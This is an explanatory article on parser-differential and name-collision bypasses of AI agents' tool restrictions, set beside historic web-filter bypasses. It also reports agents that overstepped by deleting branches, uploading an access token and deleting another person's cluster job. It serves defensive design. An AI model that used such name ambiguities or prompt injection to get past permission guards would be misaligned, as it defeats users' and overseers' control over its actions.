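# Ambiguous Names and the Bypass of AI Agents' Tool Restrictions

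## How a tool call is named, checked and run

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. Each of these abilities is a tool. A tool call is the model's request to run a named tool with given arguments, usually written in JSON, a plain-text format for labelled values. Many of the restrictions people place on agents are rules about names. A rule might allow a particular tool, block access to a particular file, or require approval for commands that start with certain words. Such a rule works only if the program that checks the name and the program that acts on it interpret the name the same way.

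The guard decides whether a tool call may run. It can be a rule list, a gateway that all calls pass through, another model, or a person clicking a button. The executor is the program that carries out the call once the guard has allowed it. The model requesting the call is separate from both. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." It produces a structured request, and other code runs the tool, either in the developer's application or, for tools such as web search, on Anthropic's servers.

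Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the open standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate servers. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its July revision, it reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits. MCP has three roles. The host is the AI application, such as a code editor. The host creates one client for each server, and that client exchanges messages only with that server. The servers hold the tools. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and obtaining consent, so the guard normally sits in the host while the executor sits in the server, and the two may be written by developers who have had no contact with each other. The standard specifies the messages that pass between them but leaves the design of the guard almost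 entirely to the host, apart from a recommendation in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* that a person should always be able to deny a call.

### One call from start to finish

Suppose a user asks an assistant what is on the calendar for Tuesday, and the assistant has a calendar server connected.

A tool's name is set in its declaration. The calendar server's developer named the tool `list_events` and added a plain-English description and a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types (here, a start date and an end date). The declaration can also include labels about the tool's behaviour and a display title for people to read, but programs identify the tool by its name.

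When the host connects, its client sends the server a `tools/list` request and the server returns its declarations. The name is now in both the server's code and the host's memory. The host does the same with every other server and, in the walk-through in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview*, merges the answers into one registry for the model. Hosts tend to rename tools at this point, because MCP calls for names to be unique only within a single server and a host with several servers has to tell their tools apart. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix, so a tool `list_events` from a server that the user configured as `calendar` becomes `mcp__calendar__list_events`. According to Anthropic's permission documentation for Claude Code, characters such as dots and spaces in the server's name become underscores. The tool now has two spellings, and the host has to keep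 track of which original name each new one stands for.

Next the declarations go to the model. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes how its system inserts them into the system message, the block of standing instructions ahead of the conversation, so the tool's name is ordinary text in the prompt. The model's answer is also text. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* describes, it is a block that contains an identifier for the call, the tool's name and an input object. In OpenAI's interface the arguments arrive as a JSON string, which the application has to decode before it can use them. The model therefore selects a tool by writing its name, and the rest of the process depends on matching that spelling to a tool.

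The guard now looks up the name in its rules. Suppose the user has allowed every tool on the calendar server whose name starts with `list_`. The name fits this pattern, so the guard lets the call through.

Then the host looks the name up again, this time to find the client connected to the right server. In the MCP walk-through's sample code, this lookup uses only the tool's name. The client sends a `tools/call` request under the original name, `list_events`, which must match the server's declaration exactly, so the prefix must be removed first. If the server is remote, the client also copies the name into a header of the web request. The server looks the name up in its own table and runs the matching function. The events return through the client to the host, which adds them to the model's context as text.

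One harmless question has thus produced two renamings, at least four copies of the name, and three lookups by the guard, the host's routing code and the server respectively. Only the guard's lookup is a security decision, but a different lookup selects the code that runs.

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, an open-source runtime for agents, write this arrangement out formally. They represent a proposed call as a record p = ⟨id, n, a, c, m⟩, where id identifies the call, n is the tool's name, a the decoded arguments, c the "resolved capability" (the actual tool that the runtime found under that name) and m some metadata. A rule consists of three tests and an outcome. It matches a call when

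q_n(p.n) ∧ q_a(p.a) ∧ q_s(Σ)

is true, that is, when the name passes the name test, the arguments pass the argument test and the runtime's current state Σ passes the state test. The outcome is then to allow the call, to prompt a person or to deny it. It is worth noticing that the name test takes n, the text, rather than c, the thing that will run. Agentao resolves n to c before it decides, inside the same program, which leaves the two little room to come apart. But where the tool lives behind an MCP server, c can only be the runtime's own entry for that tool, and the server still does its own lookup later. Jin and colleagues offer the design without formal guarantees of safety.

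### Why a call needs a guard

The best-known reason is prompt injection, in which text planted in what a model reads leads it to act for someone other than its user. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), dates the term to 2022 and attributes the problem to how developers build applications. They combine their own instructions with untrusted content in one prompt, then treat the response as if the model enforced a firm boundary between the two, which current models do not. For example, outsiders can often put text into a calendar by sending an invitation, and the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's post on tool labels mentions a demonstration in which an event description misdirected an agent that could also run code.

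How much of this problem better models will fix is debatable. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the view that such attacks "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that database injection can be. Recent measurements look more encouraging. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that the company commissioned from Trajectory Labs, with ten attempts at each of 72 injection scenarios. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded on average 0.09% of the time against Anthropic's latest models and 19.03% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Automatic review of each call reduced the OpenAI figure to 5.83%, and with Anthropic's equivalent, auto mode, none of the attacks on its models succeeded. The testers had tuned the attacks on an older Claude model, and an attacker who could adapt to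 the target would presumably do better.

Models can also take harmful actions when nobody is attacking them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* draws on an internal log of incidents in which an agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster, and attempted to change the structure of a production database. One entry involves a naming error. A user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and the agent listed the jobs on the cluster, chose the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been somebody else's. Anthropic sorts the causes of dangerous actions into overeagerness, honest mistakes, injection and a model that pursues goals of its own, and the remedy for all of them is to block the action. A guard is attractive because it can stop a deletion without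 anyone having worked out why the model attempted it.

### What guards look at

Allowlists, which list what may run, and denylists, which list what may not, fail in opposite ways when a name does not match. If an allowlist lacks a legitimate spelling, a harmless call stops or goes to a person for approval, and the user finds out at once. If a denylist lacks a spelling, the call passes to the next rule, and quite possibly nobody finds out. When no rule matches a call, Agentao uses the tool's own default, which is to prompt if the tool's metadata requires confirmation and otherwise to allow the call. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A narrow allow rule therefore cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule.

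Claude Code's rules also show how many different things a guard can match on within one product. The simplest is an exact tool name, and a deny rule on a bare name removes the tool from the model's context. A rule can instead use a wildcard pattern, but an allow pattern must start with the literal name of one MCP server, so that a single asterisk can't approve every tool of every server. Rules for reading and editing files match on the path, rules for shell commands on the command's text, and rules for web pages on the hostname. Paths, commands and hostnames are all inside the arguments, and each has its own syntax. The guard has to interpret that syntax, and the operating system, the shell or the network library will interpret it again.

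The tool labels in Claude Code's transcript can differ from the names that rules must use. For example, the transcript may show "Stop Task" for the tool named `TaskStop`, and a rule that uses "Stop Task" matches nothing. Claude Code prints a warning at startup if such a rule is a deny rule or forces a prompt.

Rules can also rely on labels that a server gives its own tools, but these are a weaker basis for a rule. An MCP server can attach hints to a tool, among them `readOnlyHint` (the tool changes nothing) and `destructiveHint` (its changes may destroy something). A tool without hints is assumed to modify its environment, possibly destructively. Clients mostly use the hints to decide whether to show a confirmation dialog, which they skip for a read-only tool from a trusted server. But the server's developer supplies the hints, and can mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. Justin Spahr-Summers,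 one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a flag it could not trust. The project decided to call all the labels hints, require clients to distrust hints from untrusted servers, and let each client decide how much weight to give them. According to the Model Context Protocol post, most clients treat a server as trusted once it is installed and make no further distinction. A rule such as "run read-only tools without asking" is then about as reliable as the user's judgement about which servers to install.

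People review this many calls poorly. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The company also had 1,053 paid testers do a coding task in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the classifier behind auto mode, a model that reviews calls before they run, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was arguing for its own product, and people may take less care in a test environment than with their own code. Still, the testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts, which looks like fatigue.

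The classifier has instructions to judge what an action actually does, not just how the command looks. In an earlier test on 52 real cases of overeager behaviour, Anthropic found that the classifier let 17% through. Claude Code still applies the name rules before the classifier, setting aside only allow rules broad enough to let an agent run arbitrary code.

### What counts as a bypass

A name-based bypass occurs when a forbidden action runs because the guard and the executor interpret the same text differently. The rule is right, and the guard applies it correctly to the call as the guard reads it. Suppose the calendar's owner has put `delete_event` on a denylist. The guard reads an incoming call, finds a name that is not on the list and lets the call pass. The server reads the same message and deletes an event. Both programs work as intended when tested alone.

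Persuading the model to make a bad request is different from bypassing the restriction. If the text of an invitation leads the model to request `delete_event` under that name, the guard finds the name on the list and refuses, so the restriction works even though the model failed. A bypass lets a bad request through, whether the request came from an injection or an honest mistake. If the guard is itself a model, it can be persuaded too, which is partly why Anthropic withholds the agent's own prose and the results of earlier tool calls from its classifier. But a classifier that approves a deletion because of a bad argument has still identified the action as a deletion.

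Damage allowed by a loose rule is not a bypass either. According to Anthropic, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands in June 2026. About 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because it runs whatever program it receives. When an agent does damage under such a rule, the guard and the executor interpret the command the same way, and the user has permitted it. A tighter rule fixes this problem, but a longer denylist does not fix a bypass if the guard still compares the wrong reading of the command with the list.

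When a rule matches command text, whether a command bypasses the rule or merely falls outside it depends on what the rule's author meant to forbid. Anthropic warns that a deny rule for a shell command covers the form the model usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program", since other forms of command can start the same program. Those other forms fall outside a rule meant to forbid only certain text. But most people who write such rules presumably mean to forbid the effect, in which case the guard has missed a command it should have blocked.

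Much of the public evidence on such failures comes from CVE records, which are entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Each record has an identifier, such as CVE-2025-54794, and briefly describes the product and the flaw. Many also have a severity score from 0 to 10, which reflects how easily an attacker could exploit the flaw and how much harm would follow, but not how often it has been exploited.

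## How differing readings of one input defeated web filters

Attackers used this kind of bypass against websites long before AI agents existed. A website usually has a filter in front of its content, such as a firewall that inspects incoming requests or a check inside the server that keeps visitors out of private folders. The filter then passes the request to other code, which interprets it again. For more than twenty years, attackers have looked for requests that the filter and that code interpret differently.

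### The condition for a bypass

Let x be a request exactly as it arrives, byte for byte. Write G(x) for the action that the guard takes x to describe, and E(x) for the action that the executor performs on receiving x. A policy sorts actions into allowed and forbidden. A bypass exists if, for some x,

the policy allows G(x) and forbids E(x).

In the calendar example, G(x) is a call to a tool that is not on the denylist, and E(x) is the deletion of an event.

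Now suppose that G(x) = E(x) for every input the system accepts. If the guard lets x through, the policy allows G(x). Since E(x) is the same action, the policy allows it too, so no x can satisfy both halves of the condition. This holds for any policy. Conversely, if the readings differ on even one accepted input x, a policy that allows G(x) and forbids E(x) fails on that input.

A difference in readings may do no harm, depending on the policy. If the policy allows both G(x) and E(x), the wrong action may run, but nothing forbidden happens. If it forbids G(x) and allows E(x), the guard blocks a harmless request.

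Because of the restriction to accepted inputs, developers can either change one program so that it reads x as the other does or have the system reject inputs on which the two differ. The cases below include both kinds of repair.

### Reducing many spellings to one

Many differences in reading come from names that can be written in several ways. For example, a file's full path and its path relative to the current folder can lead to the same file. Microsoft (2000) explained in an August security bulletin that canonicalization maps all equivalent forms of a name to a single standard one, the canonical form. A guard that compares canonical forms needs only one list entry for each thing named.

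Write c(x) for the canonical form of x, and x ≈ y when the executor treats x and y as names for the same thing. Then c needs three properties:

- if x ≈ y, then c(x) = c(y), so equivalent spellings get one form;
- if x and y name different things, then c(x) ≠ c(y), so different things keep different forms;
- c(c(x)) = c(x), so canonicalizing twice gives the same result as doing it once. Mathematicians call this idempotence.

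Nobody can tell from the text alone whether two spellings are equivalent under the relation ≈, because that depends on what the executor, the program behind the guard, will do with them.

In 2007, makers of content scanners, which search web traffic for known attacks, learned that full-width letters could hide an attack from their products. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes these wider versions of the Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese text. Some web server software, including Microsoft's, converted them to ordinary letters, but many scanners did not. Those scanners missed a forbidden word written in full-width letters, and the server then converted it to the ordinary spelling. The CERT Coordination Center, which publishes notes on software flaws, collected the vendors' responses. Its *HTTP content scanning systems full-width/half-width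 Unicode encoding bypass* (2007) lists eight vendors as affected, including Cisco, McAfee and IBM's Internet Security Systems, and twelve as not affected, though Apple and EMC were unaffected only because they sold no such scanner.

IBM changed the code that normalizes requests before its scanner searches them, so that it handled the Microsoft syntax. Stonesoft reported that its scanner had normalized requests well enough since version 4.0 and that only older versions missed the attack. Secure Computing had designed one of its products to detect such evasive encodings and either block or log them, but a software fault defeated the detection until an update in July. IBM's repair makes the scanner interpret requests as the server does. Secure Computing's design treats the unusual encoding as suspicious in itself, so the scanner does not need to decode the text exactly as each server would.

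A program can also merge names that should stay distinct. In an Internet Engineering Task Force specification for usernames, Saint-Andre warns against treating a superscript 1 as equal to the ordinary digit. Almost any application would then match the two when deciding who may log in or what they may do, and an attacker could register a name that passes for somebody else's. Merging too much hurts allowlists most, because permission for one name then admits the other, whereas missing an alternative spelling mainly hurts denylists.

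In 2013, the music service Spotify described an attack made possible by a lack of idempotence. Some years earlier, a user had posted on its support forum that he and a friend could take over other people's accounts. The forum manager challenged him to prove it, and within minutes the manager's account had a new playlist and a new password.

Spotify allowed usernames in any script and stored a canonical form of each, using a published method from the chat protocol XMPP. Attackers registered names written in unusual letter forms that resembled their victims' names. In Spotify's worked example, one pass of the canonicalization function turned such a name into "BIGBIRD", which nobody had taken, so registration succeeded. The attacker then requested a password reset and received the link at the new account's email address. When the attacker used the link, the server ran the function again, this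 time on "BIGBIRD". The second pass produced "bigbird", an existing account's name that the registration check had not covered, and the server changed that account's password.

Spotify closed registration, then reopened it a few hours later only for names that the function left unchanged. The permanent fix was a small wrapper that applied the function twice and rejected any name for which the second result differed from the first. Idempotence is easy to test this way because the tester doesn't need to know which spellings are equivalent. When c(x) is itself a name for the same thing as x, idempotence follows from the first property, because x and c(x) are then equivalent spellings and must share a form. In that case, a function that fails the test also violates the more basic first property.

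The XMPP method guaranteed idempotence only for characters in Unicode 3.2, but the attackers used letters from a later version. Twisted, the software library that implemented the method, originally raised an error on such characters. It stopped doing so when the standard library of Python, the programming language underneath it, changed between versions 2.4 and 2.5. An upgrade two layers below Spotify's own code had therefore removed the idempotence. A later standard for usernames, *RFC 7613*, no longer ties its rules to one version of Unicode.

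### Checks that came too early

A web server that offers one folder of pages to the public has to refuse paths that lead out of that folder. IIS, Microsoft's web server, refused such paths in their usual spelling but accepted them when a visitor encoded part of the path with certain Unicode characters, according to CERT/CC's *Microsoft IIS 4.0 / 5.0 vulnerable to directory traversal via extended unicode* (2000). IIS checked the path before decoding those characters, then opened whatever file the decoded path named. A stranger could therefore run programs on the server with roughly the rights of an ordinary user sitting at its keyboard. The check and the step that opened the file interpreted the path differently, even though both were part of one program written by one company.

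In an October bulletin, Microsoft (2000) directed customers to a patch it had released in August for a different flaw. In the earlier flaw, IIS found the correct file but treated it as being in the wrong folder, so it could apply the more generous permissions of a folder higher up. The patch also happened to fix the October flaw by treating the malformed address as invalid, so it no longer mattered how the two stages would have read it.

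Seven months later, IIS had nearly the same problem. Web addresses use codes for characters that would otherwise have a special meaning, such as %20 for a space. Microsoft (2001) explained that, for requests to run a program, IIS decoded the address, checked the result, and then mistakenly decoded it a second time. The server acted on the second result, which could differ from the one it had checked because decoded text can itself contain codes. CERT/CC's *IIS decodes filenames superfluously after applying security checks* (2001) noted that this flaw closely resembled the previous year's, which attackers had by then exploited widely.

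This time the patch moved the security checks to after every translation step in IIS. The protection was still incomplete, because the operating system could in principle translate the path further once IIS handed it over.

But doing those steps in the correct order protects against every spelling they can decode, including ones nobody has reported, whereas the 2000 patch dealt with one kind of malformed address.

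### Messages that two programs divide differently

Two programs can also read every character of a message the same way but parse its structure differently, for instance by assigning the same value to different fields.

CouchDB, a database from the Apache Software Foundation, had two JSON parsers, one written in Erlang and one in JavaScript. It stores user accounts as JSON documents whose `roles` field lists each user's privileges, and users may not assign roles to themselves. Apache CouchDB's *CVE-2017-12635* (2017) reports that when a document contained this field twice, CouchDB used the second copy to decide whether to accept the document and the first to decide what the new user could do. A person without privileges could therefore create an administrator. The JSON standard does not specify how to handle repeated keys, so neither parser was plainly at fault.

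The developers changed the Erlang parser to choose the last copy, as the JavaScript parser did, so both parsers in CouchDB now read a document the same way. But CouchDB still accepts ambiguous documents. Any other program that inspects documents on their way to the database must therefore also choose the last copy, and its developers may never have heard of the problem.

Programs can even differ on how many messages they find in the same stream of HTTP, the protocol that carries web requests. A proxy in front of a web server often sends many visitors' requests down a single connection, so both programs must work out where each request ends. HTTP/1.1 can mark the length of a request's body with a byte count at the start or by splitting the body into chunks that each carry their own length. Implementations differ in how they handle malformed or contradictory length information. *HTTP Request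 Smuggling* (Linhart, Klein and colleagues, 2005) showed that two devices could therefore parse the same data into different sets of requests, so that a firewall never applied its rules to a request that the server behind it carried out.

Some vendors responded quickly. Nordstrom (2005), a developer of the Squid web cache, wrote that August that the paper had led to a noticeable hardening of Squid's HTTP handling. Nordstrom believed that the patches protected Squid and the caches it forwards requests to, but that caches which forward requests to Squid might still be at risk. The patches could not correct a request that one of those caches had already misread.

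### Comparing programs by machine

Testing two programs separately will not reveal a fault that comes from differences in how they read the same input. Differential testing gives the same input to several programs meant to implement the same protocol and compares what they do with it. Researchers have used it on compilers, browsers' JavaScript engines and encryption libraries. It suits this problem because any difference between G(x) and E(x) is worth investigating, even if the tester does not know the right answer.

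Jabiyev, Sprecher and colleagues (2021), in *T-Reqs*, applied the method to request smuggling. Their tool generates valid requests from a grammar, a set of rules for building well-formed messages, and then makes small random changes to them. It sends each result to the products under test and compares how they handle the body. Earlier work had concentrated on the two headers that state a body's length, but T-Reqs varied every part of the request. The team tested ten popular servers and proxies in pairs and found many new flaws. Kaan Onarlioglu, one of the researchers, told The Daily Swig (*A new tool discovers novel HTTP request smuggling techniques*) that even flawless servers could still be insecure in combination.

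Kallus, Anantharaman and colleagues (2024) point out in *The HTTP Garden* that T-Reqs judged a proxy by passing its output to a reference parser, which could interpret that output differently from the proxy. T-Reqs could detect faults only in proxies, although later work found the most serious faults in the servers behind them. It also tried single requests at random, without using the results of earlier attempts to choose new ones.

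The HTTP Garden records the body, address and headers that each server extracts from a request. It also records what each proxy forwards, by sending the proxy's output to a program that returns it unchanged. The tool tracks which parts of the servers' code each input exercises and uses this to choose further inputs. It then discards differences that the standard permits or that disappear after a proxy's usual clean-up of the request. Kallus and colleagues reported more than 100 parsing bugs, 39 of which they classed as exploitable. Developers had fixed 68 of the bugs. Several of the bugs were in products that earlier tools had already examined. *Gudifu* (Jabiyev, Gavazzi and colleagues, 2024) likewise found significantly more discrepancies by guiding the search and extending it to the entire request.

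The other bugs could become exploitable even after years of being harmless. Many servers, for example, accept a line ending in a position where the standard forbids it. That matters only if such a server works with a second program that interprets the line ending differently and forwards it unchanged. Kallus and colleagues knew of no such program, but somebody could write one.

Testing can prove that G and E differ but not that they are equal, because it tries only some of the possible inputs. In HTTP, each better search has found differences that the previous one missed.

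### Recognizing the whole input before using it

Language-theoretic security, or LangSec, tries to design message formats so that different programs read the same input the same way. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2013), in *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory*, argue that the design of protocols and messages accounts for a large share of computer insecurity. They propose defining acceptable inputs with a simple grammar and having a program called a recognizer check the complete input against it before any other code acts on it. The recognizer rejects any input that does not fit the grammar, without trying to infer what the sender meant.

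Rejecting malformed input goes against a long tradition. Jon Postel, one of the internet's early designers, advised programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle* (Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus, 2012) traces the influence of that advice on generations of programmers. HTTP/1.1 shows the consequences. Its standard includes a formal grammar, but Kallus and colleagues note that only senders have to conform to it. In nearly all cases a receiver may interpret a malformed message as it likes, so two receivers that both accept the same message may interpret it differently. Rejection removes that freedom, but some senders' faulty messages that used to work will then fail.

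The insistence on a simple grammar comes from the theory of computation. In their talk *The Science of Insecurity*, Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2011) blame much insecurity on formats that programs cannot process safely without solving provably unsolvable problems. Deciding whether two parsers are equivalent can be such a problem. For regular grammars, which describe patterns that a program can check with a fixed amount of memory, an algorithm can always decide whether two grammars accept the same messages. The same is true of deterministic context-free grammars, which add nesting, such as brackets within brackets, but let a parser proceed without guessing. No algorithm can decide the question for all context-free grammars. A designer who chooses a format that needs more than a deterministic context-free grammar therefore has no general method of confirming that the guard and the executor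 accept the same inputs.

The two programs must also derive the same structure, or parse tree, from each input they accept. CouchDB's parsers both accepted the document with the repeated field but extracted different values from it. In the report that preceded the journal article, Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues (2011) call attacks that exploit such a mismatch "parse tree differential" attacks. The more general term is parser differential, which means that two programs read the same bytes as different things. An unambiguous grammar allows only one parse tree for each message, so if both programs follow it faithfully, G and E start from the same structure.

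However, no context-free grammar can express the rule that all the keys in a list of arbitrary length must differ, so a recognizer for CouchDB's documents would need a separate check for repeated keys. Well-formed input can also mean different things to different programs. Topcuoglu, Onarlioglu and colleagues (2025), in *HTTP Request Synchronization Defeats Discrepancy Attacks*, give the example of a web address ending in `/account/1234`. It may refer to an object of that name or to an account page with 1234 as its parameter, and a proxy cannot tell which reading the server uses. The address is valid, so a recognizer would accept it. LangSec settles the structure of a message, but someone still has to make sure that both programs interpret it the same way.

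### Why patching single spellings did not end the problem

An attacker needs only one input that the filter and the server interpret differently, and a patch for a reported spelling fixes only that spelling or close variants. Topcuoglu and colleagues describe the usual response to these attacks as reactive, with vendors adding firewall rules that match known malicious requests or removing the server quirk that the latest attack relied on. Such rules need constant maintenance and don't change how the filter interprets its input.

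The problem grows with the number of products. Ten products form 45 pairs, or 90 if their order matters, and each new product or version adds more. A fix in one program can also undo a fix elsewhere. In November 2000, Microsoft warned in a bulletin reproduced by NT Compatible that a new patch for IIS 5.0 had reopened the folder flaw described in October, even on servers that already had the earlier fix. Spotify's problem also began with an upgrade.

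Request smuggling has persisted the longest of these attacks. According to PortSwigger's *HTTP Desync Attacks*, which revived interest in it in 2019, most people had ignored it since 2005 while websites grew more vulnerable. After six more years of mitigations, Kettle concluded in *HTTP/1.1 must die* that they had hidden the problem without fixing it, and called for the industry to treat it as a flaw in the protocol. New variants were still appearing when Kettle (2026) presented at the Black Hat conference. Newer versions of HTTP prevent the basic form of smuggling, which suggests that changing the format can fix what patches did not. But they don't stop systems from reading paths and host names differently, and proxies still mostly use HTTP/1.1 to reach the servers behind them.

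Topcuoglu and colleagues propose that servers compare their readings directly. The first server to handle a request adds a header recording the path, the host name and, if known in advance, the body length that it used. The next server processes the request as usual and compares its own values with the recorded ones. If they match, it adds its values and forwards the request; otherwise, it closes the connection. For bodies that arrive in chunks, the length follows later in the stream. Each server must record the values it finally acted on, because it may change a value after parsing it. Because the servers check that G(x) = E(x) for each request, nobody has to prove it for all possible inputs.

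A cryptographic signature on the request can show that two servers received the same bytes, but it would not stop the many attacks of this kind that work without changing any bytes along the way.

The team built prototypes for Apache, NGINX, HAProxy, Varnish and Cloudflare, and tested the defence in three case studies based on real attacks. By default the values must match exactly. But some proxies rewrite addresses for legitimate reasons, and their operators have to write a custom check that permits only the intended change. Servers that do not support the scheme can stay in the chain as long as they pass the added information along. Protection ends at the last server that takes part, so if the program that finally acts on the request does not take part, its reading of the request is not checked.

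## Two tools under one name

An agent's host can create an ambiguous name just by merging the tools of several servers into one list, because the servers' developers may have independently chosen the same name. The web cases, by contrast, required an attacker to send a message that two programs read differently. Microsoft Research's *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* catalogued about 12,600 tools from 1,470 servers in two public registries and found that 775 had colliding names. Thirty-two servers had a tool called `search`, eleven had `get_user` and ten had `list_tables`. Most users connect only a few servers and will rarely see a clash, but someone who connects two databases or two search services has a fair chance of one.

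Calls have gone to the wrong server as a result. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reported in *MCP Tools Name Collision Causing Cross-Service Tool Call Failures* that a `get_file_contents` call meant for the note-taking program Obsidian went to GitHub's tool of the same name, which rejected it because it had no `owner` argument. In *MCP Server Tool Collision*, a call to list tables in the database service Airtable went to Supabase, another database service, even though the two tools had different names, each including its server's name. A reply in a third thread, *CRITICAL BUG*, confirmed the problem and suggested running one server at a time or renaming the servers until Cursor's team could deal with it.

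These users noticed because the two tools took different arguments. If the arguments had matched, the call would have run on the wrong server without an error. A guard that allowed the Airtable name would then have let through an action on Supabase.

### MCP's rules and the providers' limits

The rules for tool names in the 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) are all recommendations. Names should have 1 to 128 characters and use only unaccented Latin letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and dots. Software should treat them as case-sensitive, so `getUser` and `getuser` are two different tools. Names need to be unique only within a server, so a client that merges several servers should have its own way to tell identical names apart, such as prefixing them with a server identifier.

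The rules began as SEP-986, one of the formal proposals through which the project changes its standard. In the accepted text, which Model Context Protocol keeps as a historical record, the limit was 64 characters, the forward slash was also legal, and names were to be unique "within their namespace". The proposal listed its security implications as "None", on the grounds that a standard format adds no new risks. That is fair for the format itself, but anyone who writes a rule about a name needs to know the scope in which the name is unique, and SEP-986 did not define "namespace". The proposal also called for developers to keep old, non-conforming names working as aliases for at least one major version. During that time, a denylist needs both names to block the tool.

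Because the rules are only recommendations, libraries enforce them differently. The official Python library, documented in Model Context Protocol's *tool_name_validation*, logs a warning about a bad name and registers the tool anyway. ExMCP, an Elixir library, follows the November 2025 revision, which already set the 128-character limit and excluded slashes. It treats the rules as requirements and returns an error for a bad name.

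The merged list must also follow the naming rules of the company that provides the model. Anthropic's *Define tools* allows names of up to 128 characters but no dots. An earlier version of the page, from when Claude Opus 4.8 was the latest Opus model, had a limit of 64. OpenAI's programming library documents a limit of 64 and also excludes dots. In *Clarifying tool name rules for MCP and OpenAI APIs*, on the company's forum, a developer described a rejection for a 66-character name that MCP permits. One of MCP's examples of a valid name, `admin.tools.list`, is invalid at both companies. Providers also reject any request that contains two tools with the same name, as Microsoft Research noted in a talk about its survey. A client that merges servers therefore often can't pass on their tool names unchanged.

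### How renaming merges tools

Clients usually change a tool's name by replacing characters that the provider rejects and adding a label for the server. Either change can give two tools the same name.

Two different tool names can become identical when a client replaces characters in them. The Microsoft Research survey found tools named `search-web` and `search_web`, which would have the same name if a client turned hyphens into underscores. Such rewriting is common because unusual characters in names can cause errors. GitLab's fix for its Duo assistant cleans MCP tool names because spaces and backticks had caused the service to fail. In an issue in OurWorld's code repository, a developer found the tool `agent_run` listed twice for Google's Gemini and thought that rewriting had probably given two registrations the same name.

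Adding the server's label can cause the same problem. Suppose a client joins the label to the tool's name with an underscore, and a user has connected two servers, `files` and `files_read`. The first has a tool `read_all` and the second has a tool `all`. Then

`files` + `_` + `read_all` = `files_read_all`

`files_read` + `_` + `all` = `files_read_all`

and one string stands for two tools on two servers. Nothing in the string shows where the label ends, because underscores can occur in both halves. Anthropic advises developers to put the service first, as in `github_list_prs`, which works for a developer who chooses all the names. A client that joins names chosen by strangers has no such control.

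A rule can match unintended tools even when no two tools have exactly the same name. A user who allows `files_*` to permit every tool on the server `files` also allows every tool on a server named `files_read`.

The client needs an injective mapping, a renaming that never gives two different things the same new name. One way to get it is to reserve a separator. If no server label may contain a hyphen, the client can join with a hyphen, and the first hyphen in the result always marks the end of the label. To see why this is injective, suppose that two pairs of label and tool, (s, t) and (s′, t′), produce the same string:

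s-t = s′-t′.

The first hyphen is in the same place on both sides, so s = s′. The rest of the string must match too, so t = t′. The tool's own name may contain hyphens. With a two-character separator such as a double underscore, the label must not contain the separator, and it also must not end in an underscore, or the boundary could shift by one character.

A system that reserves a character to separate labels from tool names has to refuse some names. Narrative's *Invalid Caller-Declared Tool Name* describes a data platform that joins labels and tools with a hyphen and treats a name without a hyphen as a tool declared by the customer. The platform therefore rejects any customer's tool with a hyphen in its name. ToolRegistry, a Python library, used a dot as its separator until OpenAI stopped accepting dots in April 2025. It then switched to a hyphen, which doesn't appear in its function names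 because the library already converts them to lower-case words joined by underscores.

A switch like that renames every prefixed tool at once, so deny rules written for the old names silently stop matching.

The client can instead put the length of the label first, so the two tools in the example become `5_files_read_all` and `10_files_read_all`. A program reads the digits up to the first underscore, takes that many of the following characters as the label, skips one underscore, and reads the rest as the tool's name. This method doesn't reserve any characters, but the names are ugly, and the model has to copy them correctly.

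Neither method can undo a merge that has already happened. If the client has turned `search-web` into `search_web`, joining that name to a label correctly doesn't restore the hyphen. The replacement step must be injective as well. One way to do this is to write each disallowed character as a code, as web addresses do with %20 for a space.

Each label must also belong to only one server. Under the MCP specification, clients should not rely on the name a server reports for itself, because two servers can report the same one. The client can avoid this by assigning the labels itself and checking that each is unique.

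### The WeKnora advisory

WeKnora, an open-source framework from the Chinese company Tencent for searching and analysing documents, gave each MCP tool an internal name of the form `mcp_{service}_{tool}`. GitHub's March 2026 advisory *WeKnora Vulnerable to Tool Execution Hijacking via Ambigous Naming Convention* reported that the client cleaned the service and tool names separately and joined them with an underscore, so different pairs could produce the same name. The client's registry, which mapped names to tools, also did not check whether a name was taken, so a later registration silently replaced an earlier one.

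The model, and any person or rule that relied on the name, treated it as referring to the legitimate service's tool, but the registry had stored another server's tool under that name. In the notation used for web filters, G(x) was a call to the trusted service and E(x) was a call to whichever server had registered last. The provider's check for duplicates could not detect the conflict because the overwrite had left only one tool with that name.

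The attack required a user to connect a malicious server, which could then take over another service's tool. The US National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-30856 Detail* (2026) lists leaks of the system prompt and the conversation among the consequences, and possibly the use of other tools with the user's privileges. The attack also relied on prompt injection, which was possible because WeKnora passed tool descriptions and results to the model unfiltered. The injection got the model to call a tool, and the name collision determined which server received the call.

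GitLab's *CVE-2026-30856* (2026) scores the flaw's severity at 5.9 out of 10, assuming that the attack is difficult but exposes a lot of confidential data. GitHub also rates the flaw as moderate, but assumes that the attack is easy and exposes a limited amount of data.

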